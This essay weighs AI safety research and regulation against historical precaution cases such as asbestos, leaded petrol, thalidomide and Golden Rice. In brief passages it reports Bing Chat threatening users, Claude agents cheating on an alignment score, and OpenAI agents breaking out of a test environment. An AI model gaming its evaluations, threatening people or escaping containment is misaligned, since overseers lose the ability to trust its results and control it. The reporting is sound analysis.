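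Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued with Christiano about this soon after ChatGPT came out. Habryka thought that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano accepted that figure once he learned that Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion. But Christiano still estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought forward artificial general intelligence by only one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he thought the new money went more directly into building it.

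They also disagreed about what would have happened without RLHF. Christiano believed that others would have developed it, and that ordinary training on examples of good conversations would have made ChatGPT about as successful. Habryka cited Bing Chat, which had threatened users. He believed that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method, and concluded that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable. This evidence is weak because it relies on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained the model.

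Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, so his figures imply that the world lost at least a month or two because of RLHF. Christiano defended the method by arguing that researchers can't work productively on harder alignment problems until they have put basic solutions into practice. He also argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then sped up more abruptly. Neither man estimated how much RLHF had reduced the danger, so we can't tell from their numbers whether it was worth the lost time. RLHF is also an extreme case, because few safety methods have contributed to such a successful product.

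### When a safety score measures capability

A laboratory may also present ordinary progress as safety progress. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how easily this can happen. They scored 26 chat models on a set of capability tests and combined each model's results into a single score, which captured about 71 percent of the variation. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking on capability, where 100 percent means the same order and −100 percent the reverse. Capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average.

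| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
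| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |

If a safety score rises as models become more capable, research that raises it achieves little, because the score would have risen anyway. More capable models were worse at resisting sycophancy, however, so that problem probably needs research of its own. The study shows that many safety tests cannot distinguish safety progress from capability progress, but it does not show that safety research speeds up capability research.

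Later work has found that the link between safety scores and general capability depends heavily on how safety is measured. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results from four safety benchmarks for AI agents, run on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. The main R-Judge score had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

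The benchmarks also ranked the same models differently. Llama-3.1-8B ranked first of 18 models at not carrying out harmful tasks, but last at recognising harmless records. The first seven models seemed to show a trade-off between these two abilities, but it disappeared when Wang and colleagues tested 18. Ren and colleagues used only 26 chat models, so some of their correlations may also be unstable.

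*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to measure the same capability usually ranked models similarly, while those meant to measure the same aspect of safety did not. A laboratory can therefore often find a safety benchmark on which its newest model has improved. The disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the safety benchmarks are bad, because "safety" can cover several unrelated properties.

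### AI systems as alignment researchers

If AI will soon do alignment research better than people, delaying that research might make sense. In April 2026, Anthropic tested whether AI could do better than people on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The weak model stands in for humans who will have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model is no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it reaches its full ability.

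Two human researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which shared a forum and had only vague starting instructions, reached 0.97 in five more days. This took 800 hours of AI work and cost about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*. Anthropic's technical account adds that the agents found unexpected ways to cheat on the score. The gains disappeared when Anthropic tried the approach on a production model, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

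Four months later, Claude trained models to avoid ten common failures, including deception. According to Anthropic (2026), Claude's best method against deception preserved the model's capabilities, worked on a model 4.5 times as large and beat ideas from experienced researchers. The improvement also held up in a separate automated audit. This is better evidence than the April result, but Anthropic was testing its own product, and its *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

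Suppose people do one unit of safety research a year, and from the fourth year AI does ten units a year. If the danger arrives at the end of the fourth year, the three earlier years of human work raise the total from 10 to 13, a fairly small gain. If it arrives a year sooner, the human work is the only safety research done. Waiting for better tools therefore relies on their arriving well before the danger. Waiting may be a mistake if the same tools speed up capability research more than safety research, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure.

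The experiments also change which early work is worth doing. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck is moving from coming up with and testing ideas to designing evaluations that AI researchers can work towards without gaming them. This favours putting off problems whose solutions can be clearly scored and starting now on designing the evaluations. Ord would probably have agreed, since a good evaluation remains useful whichever method turns out to work.

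### What nobody has measured

Nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research averts, because the chance of catastrophe cannot be observed with or without it. Gan therefore had to assume the size of this effect, and Amodei's hopes for an extra year or two are also based on judgement.

The available figures measure things other than risk reduction. Counts of papers, staff and compute show effort, and citations show which work other researchers notice. Benchmarks show how models behave in tests, and Wang and colleagues found that these tests can disagree. Individual results also often lack a clear margin of error. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) finds that alignment papers usually admit their limitations but rarely set out their uncertainty in a structured way.

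The number of safety papers at the three conferences rose more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2026, yet in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. The agents might have behaved worse without the papers, so the breakout does not show that the papers were useless. A laboratory could learn more by training two copies of a model, one with a safety method and one without, and counting how often each tries to deceive its testers or escape. This comparison would measure failures in tests rather than catastrophes, and its results would be misleading if the models could tell they were being tested.

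## Late and early action on other technologies

Histories of other dangerous products record when somebody first warned of the danger, when a government acted, and how many people fell ill in between. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a sequel to a 2001 volume, collects such histories for the European Union, and most of them are about acting too late. Critics of early regulation cite cases such as slow drug approval, closed nuclear reactors and a rice that farmers waited two decades to plant. Most of these accounts include a numerical estimate, and its reliability depends on the baseline used.

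### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust consisted of sharp, glass-like particles that injured workers' lungs. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a sick man of 33 who said that he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. According to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, nobody checked his account. Murray told a government inquiry in 1906 that factories now took more care over dust, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

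Good evidence that asbestos harms workers came in 1930, when a government study of 363 asbestos workers found the lung disease asbestosis in a quarter of them and in 66 percent of those with 20 years or more in the job. These figures were probably too low because the study left out workers who had already quit through illness. Britain brought in dust rules in 1931, but they covered only some manufacturing, and inspectors prosecuted two companies before 1969. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. By 1964 most experts also accepted that asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer that can follow a few months' exposure and usually kills within a year of diagnosis. Britain adopted a full ban in 1998 and the EU followed.

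The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* to the 2001 volume dates the delay from Deane's 1898 report to the British ban, a span of about a century. But in 1898 nobody had counted the deaths, and no government was close to banning asbestos. The delay is 68 years if counted from 1930, or 34 if counted from 1964.

Gee and Greenberg cite a forecast of 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos deaths in the EU over the following 35 years. That figure overstates the deaths caused by delay, because many of those people had breathed the dust before anyone knew about mesothelioma. A Dutch study comes closer to measuring the harm caused by delay. It estimated that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030, and 41 billion of 67 billion guilders in costs. The study was done for Greenpeace, and its estimate holds only if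 builders had obeyed the ban and had a substitute for asbestos. They probably did have one, since many American oil refineries already used mineral wool in the 1940s and 1950s.

Asbestos also saved lives. According to a 1919 estimate, it could have prevented 95 percent of the 2,216 deaths in the world's theatre fires of the 1870s and 1880s, or about 2,100 deaths over two decades. By the mid-1990s, asbestos was killing around 3,000 people a year in Britain alone.

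The diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, which Gee and Greenberg think explains much of the delay. Factories kept getting less dusty, so owners could always say that the sick had worked in earlier, dustier conditions and that current conditions were safe. Nobody could disprove this for another 20 years, and by then the air was cleaner again and owners could repeat the argument.

### Leaded petrol

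In the early 1920s General Motors needed an additive to stop its new engines knocking, and its chemist Thomas Midgley chose tetraethyl lead. In 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect in busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked about this, Midgley replied that the company had no experimental data but expected the average street to be free of detectable lead. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning within days, and New York banned the sale of leaded petrol.

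The Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925 that lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that lead poisoning would come on so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. The Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee had seven months and examined 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, it found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might show otherwise and urged the government to keep studying the question. The government did not, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the research.

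This pause lasted about as long as the one the 2023 open letter asked for, and it ended in the wrong decision. Seven months was too short to reveal a harm that builds up over years, and the committee studied adults when the main victims would be children.

In December 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol. The agency estimated that this would require an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day, while the industry claimed a million in an advertisement. General Motors had by then turned against lead because it ruined the catalytic converters that the company needed to meet clean-air rules. Between 1976 and 1980 the use of lead in petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent. The ban on leaded petrol was complete in 1996.

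McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that more than 170 million living Americans had high lead levels as young children. They calculated that lead had reduced the population's total IQ by 824 million points as of 2015. KFF Health News' *Exposure To Lead In Gas As Kids Dulled IQ* (2022) gives the loss as 2.6 points per person, which is the average over all Americans, not just the 170 million.

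The paper's abstract refers only to "lead", although press reports blamed petrol, and children also took in lead from paint, water pipes and food cans. A ban in 1925 would therefore have saved fewer than 824 million points among these people. But the estimate leaves out everyone who had died by 2015 and every other country. It also leaves out what the substitute would have cost. In 1921 Midgley drove a car on a blend with 30 percent alcohol and praised the fuel, but he thought alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. Tests for the US navy in 1933 found that petrol with 20 percent alcohol performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol.

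Needleman was involved in the events he describes. His 1979 study linked lead in children's milk teeth to lower IQ, and the industry attacked both his results and his character. His involvement is a reason to read his account of motives with some care, but the dates and the fall in blood lead levels do not depend on him.

### Asking for more proof

At a 1925 conference on leaded petrol, several scientists wanted the industry to prove the fuel safe. Frank Howard of Ethyl asked whether the country should give up an "apparent gift of God" because some animals had died in some experiments. After that, scientists had to prove that leaded petrol was dangerous, which took about 50 years.

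Cigarette makers used the same method on a larger scale. Studies in Britain and the United States tied smoking to lung cancer in 1950. In January 1954 the American companies placed advertisements in hundreds of newspapers, saying there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promising to fund research. The Surgeon General named smoking as a cause of lung cancer in 1964, fourteen years after the first strong studies. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, wrote, "Doubt is our product." Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed 17.7 million Americans early since the 1964 report, and that about 8 million more would have died early without the report and the controls that followed. The 8 million figure depends on a model of how people would otherwise have smoked, but it is so large that even a few years' delay must have killed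 a great many people.

Historians can compare what the oil industry said publicly about climate change with what it knew privately. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes found in 2023 that between 63 and 83 percent of the global warming projections made by Exxon's own scientists from 1977 to 2003 were accurate. Yet in 2000 the company published an advertisement headed "Unsettled Science".

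A call for more proof, like those Casper and colleagues quote, shows little by itself. A better test is whether those who want more evidence allow others to gather it. Ethyl failed this test. The government's Bureau of Mines had to get the company's approval before publishing its reports on leaded petrol. After the geochemist Clair Patterson showed in 1965 that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors, visitors from Ethyl offered him money for more favourable research. He refused, and soon lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. An AI company that opposes rules for lack of evidence could pass the test by letting outside testers in and allowing them to publish.

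Delay can also happen without anyone acting in bad faith. British factory inspectors considered asbestos in 1912 and 1917 and both times found the evidence insufficient. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes delay to scientists who wait for very strong evidence as well as to companies with money at stake.

### Thalidomide and the drugs nobody missed

Drug regulation is the usual example of the opposite error. From 1957 to 1961 doctors in dozens of countries gave pregnant women thalidomide, a sedative, and more than 10,000 had babies with missing or shortened limbs or other damage. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the manufacturer for more safety data until reports of the birth defects arrived from Europe. Congress responded in 1962 with a law requiring companies to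 show that a new drug worked, as well as that it was safe, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that the law had done patients far more harm than good. About 40 new drugs a year had reached the American market in the decade before the law, and about 16 a year did so afterwards. Peltzman projected how many new drugs there would have been if the earlier link between innovation and market size had continued. The projection came to about 40 a year, so he attributed the whole drop to the law.

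In 1978, the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas used Britain as the baseline instead. The number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but about threefold in Britain, which had no such law. If the American decline would have matched Britain's without the law, then the law doubled the cost of a new drug, and something else, perhaps a shortage of easy discoveries, tripled it. The comparison is imperfect because Britain set up its own drug safety committee after thalidomide.

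The law also had benefits that a count of new drugs leaves out. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products approved before 1962, it found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. But the new requirement to prove effectiveness does not deserve credit for keeping out thalidomide, since Kelsey had already done that under the old law.

Officials face more pressure to avoid approving a harmful drug than to avoid delaying a useful one. People maimed by an approved drug appear in newspapers and at hearings, while those who die waiting for a drug die of a disease they already had, and their families do not know that anyone could have helped. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA, complained in 1974 that Congress had held countless hearings on drugs his agency had approved and none that he could find on its failure to approve one. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *More late lessons from early warnings*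 makes the related point that any decision also prevents other help and harm, which might have gone to different people.

People harmed by slow drug approval often go unnoticed, but in October 1988 AIDS patients and their supporters protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to drugs. The agency created quicker routes to approval, and a 1992 law let it charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew had caused the loss of at most 56,000. This suggests that the FDA had been too slow to review applications before 1992, but it does not show that the tests it required were too strict.

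Asbestos had invisible victims too. Workers at British plants used to tell Gee, then a union safety adviser, about the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party, overlooking those who had died. The main difference between the two cases is that drug companies need permission to sell a drug and asbestos companies needed none, so official hesitation delays drugs but kept asbestos on sale.

### Reactors and rice

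After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 nuclear reactors within months and scheduled the rest for closure. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant records to estimate how electricity would have been generated if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. A 2019 version of the paper put the cost of the phase-out at about $12 billion a year, mostly from about 1,100 extra deaths a year due to air pollution. The version published in 2022 put it at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

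They concluded that a government would have to overestimate the danger of nuclear accidents considerably to think the closures worthwhile. They assumed that Germany would have built as many wind turbines and solar panels if the reactors had kept running. If closing the reactors helped to win votes for renewable energy, the closures cost less than they estimated. But the cost would have to be several times lower to change their conclusion, because reactors in normal operation cause so few deaths.

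Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice that contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of vitamin A blinds and kills young children in poor countries. The rice's inventors announced it in 2000, but no country approved it for farmers until the Philippines did in 2021, and a court there stopped its cultivation in 2024. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life in a decade because of the delay. Using a model of option value, like those for AI, they calculated that the feared harm would have to be about $199 million a year for waiting to make sense.

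Their baseline assumes that Indian farmers would have grown the rice from the early 2000s. But the rice of 2000 contained very little beta-carotene, and a version with up to 23 times as much appeared only in 2005. The anthropologists Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover have argued that breeders then struggled to get good yields, and that activists and regulators were not the main obstacle. If they are right, much of the 1.4 million is due to ordinary difficulties in plant breeding. Regulation probably still accounts for some of it, since each round of trials for a modified crop needs permits that an ordinary crop does not.

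### A pause that ended

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might infect people. Scientists everywhere seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these precautions into detailed guidelines in 1976. It began relaxing them at the end of the decade as tests showed that the danger was much smaller than feared.

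The pause itself delayed a few kinds of experiment by about seven months. The guidelines held researchers back more. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make insulin with human genes had to work in a British germ-warfare laboratory, because the rules required the highest level of containment, and the attempt failed. But Genentech succeeded that same year using artificial genes, which the rules did not cover, so the guidelines probably did little to delay human insulin for diabetics. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter.

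Nobody knows whether the pause prevented an accident, but it gave people time to write rules before the technology spread, and it may have kept Congress from passing a much stricter law. It was also easier to arrange than a halt in AI would be, because few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public money, and companies had hardly begun to invest. After work resumed, the NIH kept testing how dangerous it was and could tighten or loosen its rules accordingly. After the leaded petrol pause, by contrast, the US government handed the question of safety back to the manufacturer in 1926.

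### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The 2001 volume contained only cases of acting too late. The editors had invited industry representatives to suggest cases of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. For the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Tickner searched for such cases themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They collected 88 alarms that critics of regulation had called false. They counted an alarm as false only if a government had acted on it and scientists later had "high confidence" (at least 67 percent) that the suspected danger did not exist.

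| Their verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No government acted | 11 | The measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the danger too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one danger would create another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

"The Precautionary Principle and False Alarms: Lessons Learned" concludes that fear of false alarms is misplaced. It identifies four real false alarms: the labelling of saccharin as a possible cause of cancer, the slow approval of food irradiation, the American swine flu vaccination of 1976, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize for fear of a crop disease. In the last two, a government rushed out a measure rather than imposing a restriction.

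In the swine flu case, a new strain resembling the 1918 virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. President Ford decided to vaccinate everyone. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease spread, which would have kept the option open, but others thought distribution would then take too long. The expected epidemic never came, but about 40 million people were vaccinated before the government stopped the programme because vaccinated people were developing a rare paralysing disease more often than others. By mid-December 1976 there were 107 cases of the disease and six deaths.

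The programme cost about $225 million, including lawsuits. The 1957 flu had killed 70,000 people in the country and cost it $7 billion. By the rule that acting is the better bet when *p* is greater than *F*/*M*, the programme was justified if the chance of a similar epidemic was above about 3 percent and the vaccine would have stopped it. The alarm was false, but the decision was perhaps still reasonable. Hansen and Tickner reach a similar conclusion.

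Only 32 of the 88 cases have a clear verdict on whether the danger was real. Of these, 28 dangers were real and 4 were false, so the error rate is one in eight, not the 5 percent that comes from dividing 4 by 88. If every undecided case turned out to be a false alarm on which a government had acted, the rate would be 36 in 64, more than half. The true rate could be almost anywhere between one in eight and 36 in 64, and it would still cover only the alarms that critics had picked out, most of them from four publications.

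Cox (2007) replied in *Regulatory False Positives* that an earlier journal version of the review used questionable criteria to label many highly uncertain risks as "real". The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group writing on Cambridge Network, objected that the review classed mobile phones and genetically modified crops as undecided. It also objected that the measles vaccine was classed as undecided, but the table shows that it was not. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

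A bigger problem is that the count of false alarms includes only cases where the danger didn't exist, while the dispute is mostly about whether the response did more good than harm. Nuclear accidents are a real danger, but closing German reactors probably killed more people than it saved. DDT is dangerous, and it also kills the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Cases like these can't count as false alarms under that definition. *Precaution (Of A Sort) Without Principle*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, criticizes the assumption that overregulation does little harm, and a count of false alarms can't rebut that criticism.

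Their definition also makes false alarms hard to find. If a government bans a harmless product, people stop using it, researchers lose interest, and the evidence that would clear it may never be collected. Missed dangers are easier to find because a dangerous product that stays on sale eventually harms people, and researchers can count the cases.

### What these cases cannot show

The European Environment Agency's editors and the critics of regulation both chose their cases knowing how they ended. For the 2013 volume, the editors took advice from the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy whose founders included Irving Selikoff, one of the scientists who exposed the dangers of asbestos. To find out how often early warnings are right, someone would have to list every warning given in, say, 1925, including forgotten ones, and trace the outcome of each. Nobody has done this. The agency's *Conclusions*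 to the 2001 volume also concede that some of the costs of inaction could not have been foreseen, so not every government that acted late was negligent.

The harms in these cases also grew with use and left survivors who could learn from them. When Americans burned less leaded gasoline, the lead levels in their children's blood fell within a few years, so even a government that acted 50 years late could still prevent harm. None of the cases involves extinction, which would leave no one to learn from it, and the record of asbestos and lead can't be used to estimate how likely extinction is.

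Asbestos, leaded petrol and Golden Rice did not help to develop their successors. Another year of asbestos use exposed people to another year of dust, but it did not make factories better at inventing new minerals. If AI can do AI research, waiting a year to act could mean facing a much more capable system. Restriction could also do more harm, because delaying an AI that speeds up medicine would postpone every treatment it might have found, whereas delaying Golden Rice postponed one crop. The losses from leaded petrol or Golden Rice therefore can't be scaled up to estimate the losses from acting late or early on AI.

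## What happened when AI was regulated, restricted or paused

AI has a short regulatory record. Since 2023, an Italian regulator has forced a chatbot off the Italian market, the US government has forced a company to withdraw two models, and the two leading laboratories have halted parts of their own training. Researchers have measured some of the short-run effects on work and business well, but nobody has measured how much harm any of these actions prevented.

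### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said the company had no legal basis for training on the data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding an age check and a form that let people opt out of having their data used for training.

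Italy's ban on ChatGPT makes a good natural experiment because it came suddenly, applied to one country and had nothing to do with how Italian programmers were doing. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who use GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They measured how likely each programmer was to release a finished version of some software in a given hour. In the first two working days of the ban, the Italians' output fell by about half relative to the others', and then it recovered. Activities that ChatGPT cannot help with, such as adding a colleague to a project, hardly changed, which makes it more likely that the ban caused the drop.

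Italians also got round the ban. The two economists found a jump in the use of virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, and of Tor, which hides a user's location. They found no drop in output over the first weekend, perhaps because people working from home could set up these tools more easily.

Their larger follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), suggests the loss was much smaller. It covers more than 36,000 GitHub users and measures the quality of their work as well as the quantity. Experienced programmers' overall output did not systematically change. They became slightly less productive at routine tasks such as debugging, but this loss shrank within days. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work. The first study counted only releases, which are rare, so a few missing ones could halve the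 total without much loss of work.

Investors reacted more strongly. The accounting researcher Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that during the ban, Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI had stock returns about 9 percent lower than those of less exposed ones. Four weeks without one chatbot is unlikely to have done that much damage, so shareholders were probably pricing in the risk of further restrictions.

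These studies measure the cost of a short ban that people could evade, imposed when few companies relied on chatbots. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on an OpenAI model, stayed available in Italy throughout. A ban of the same length today would probably cost far more. No one has put a value on the age check and the form that Italians gained.

### What a privacy law did to apps and investment

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, governs much of the data that AI companies use, though it is not an AI law. Economists have had eight years to study it. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied apps, while Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied venture investment. Mert Demirer and colleagues used the records of a large cloud-computing provider. Garrett Johnson and colleagues counted the outside companies, such as advertising and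 analytics firms, whose technology loads when somebody visits a website.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Janssen and colleagues | 4.1 million apps in Google's store, before and after the law | About a third of apps left the store, and the number of new ones fell by half |
| Jia, Jin and Wagman | Young technology companies in the EU and the United States | 17.6 percent fewer deals a week, and 39.6 percent less money in the average deal |
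| Demirer and colleagues | Similar companies in the EU and the United States | 26 percent less data stored and 15 percent less computing |
| Johnson and colleagues | The same websites before and after the law | 15 percent fewer outside companies at first, with a recovery by the end of 2018 |

Janssen and colleagues had no comparison group unaffected by the law, because Google's store sells the same apps almost everywhere. If Google changed anything else in the store at about the same time, their estimate includes the effect of that change too. They also used a structural model to estimate that, in the long run, the law reduced both app use and the value of apps to consumers by about a third. That figure depends on how well developers can predict which apps will succeed. If they can't predict this at all, losing half of all new apps means losing about half of the future hits, but if they can,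 few people would have used most of the missing apps.

The investment study uses an American comparison group, so spillover may distort its results. Any money that investors moved from Europe to the United States counts twice, as a loss in Europe and a gain in the United States. The figures in the table also come from an early version that covered only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

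Demirer and colleagues' estimate is probably the best guide to lasting effects, since their data cover seven years. They calculated that companies behaved as if the law had made data 20 percent more expensive. AI needs both data and computing, so a similar law aimed at AI could slow its adoption noticeably. Their study does not measure privacy gains. Johnson and colleagues come closest to doing so, and they found a gain that faded within months.

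### The AI Act and its postponement

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and requires companies that make "high-risk" systems to manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or marks exams.

Estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act vary widely. In 2021 the European Commission put it at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that the system complies. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, calculated that a small company with one such system might pay up to €400,000, and that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Both used figures from a study led by CEPS, a Brussels research institute. CEPS replied that most of the €400,000 was for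 setting up a quality management system, which many companies already have, and that only 5 to 15 percent of AI systems would be high-risk. Much of the gap therefore depends on which procedures a company already has. A medical device maker that already documents everything would pay roughly the Commission's figure, while a start-up with no procedures might pay something like the think tank's.

Companies have also delayed or withheld products in Europe. Google's Bard chatbot reached EU users in July 2023, four months after it reached Americans. Apple's AI features came to iPhones in the EU about five months after their American launch in October 2024. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its new models that handle images as well as text in the EU. Other laws explain these decisions better than the AI Act, which people often blame. Google and Meta were dealing with questions from data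 protection regulators, and Apple cited the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, so all three would probably have done the same without the AI Act.

The five months without Apple's features also spared most iPhone users in the EU from its faulty AI summaries of news alerts. Apple suspended the summaries in January 2025 after they had attributed false headlines to the BBC.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026 for most systems and a year later for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. In July 2026, The National Law Review reported that an amendment had moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The technical standards on how to comply were not ready.

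The postponement saves less than the full cost of compliance, because companies will still have to comply later. Suppose a company needs a new quality management system that costs €260,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to run, figures in line with CEPS's. A delay of 16 months saves it about €95,000 in running costs. Paying the setup cost later saves about €16,000 more at an interest rate of 5 percent. The total, about €111,000, is about a third of the cost of setting up the system and running it for a year. A competitor that prepared on time saves only the running costs, and only if it shuts its new system down. The Commission expected its package of digital reforms to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that package also covers data protection and cybersecurity rules.

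The delay harms people whom faulty software wrongly turns down for a job or a loan in the meantime. Nobody counts them, and nobody knows how many of those mistakes the duties would have prevented. Data protection and discrimination law still gives them some protection. The delay may also have a permanent effect, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change the design significantly. Some of the systems launched in those 16 months may therefore never have to comply.

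None of this has much to do with catastrophe. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, which began in August 2025, and the amendment did not postpone them in the same way. The code of practice for these models suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most safety evaluations, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR, the outside tester, got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before its release, which was apparently the longest documented period for any recent model at the time. Following this suggestion adds no time for a company that already allows 20 business days, and at most about a month for others.

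### California and Washington

In September 2024, California Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to adopt a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if they failed to take reasonable care. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Most of SB 1047's duties would have started in January 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The veto therefore delayed the milder duties by about a year and kept the audit and shutdown requirements from taking effect.

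Whether that mattered for safety depends on what happens during training. SB 53's definition of a critical incident mostly requires a death, an injury or something close to a catastrophe, so a break-in by an AI agent that hurts nobody may not count. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 in 2024, has since asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Roughly similar rules could have been in force 18 months before the OpenAI breakout of July 2026, but they might not have prevented it, because OpenAI believed its environment was secure.

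Companies can also comply with a law formally without changing how they make decisions. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy SB 53 and kept another to guide its real decisions. If other companies do the same, the number of published plans will be a poor measure of the law's effect.

The federal government has mostly tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The House's ban would have blocked California's SB 53 before anyone could learn whether it worked, without creating a federal safety law to replace it.

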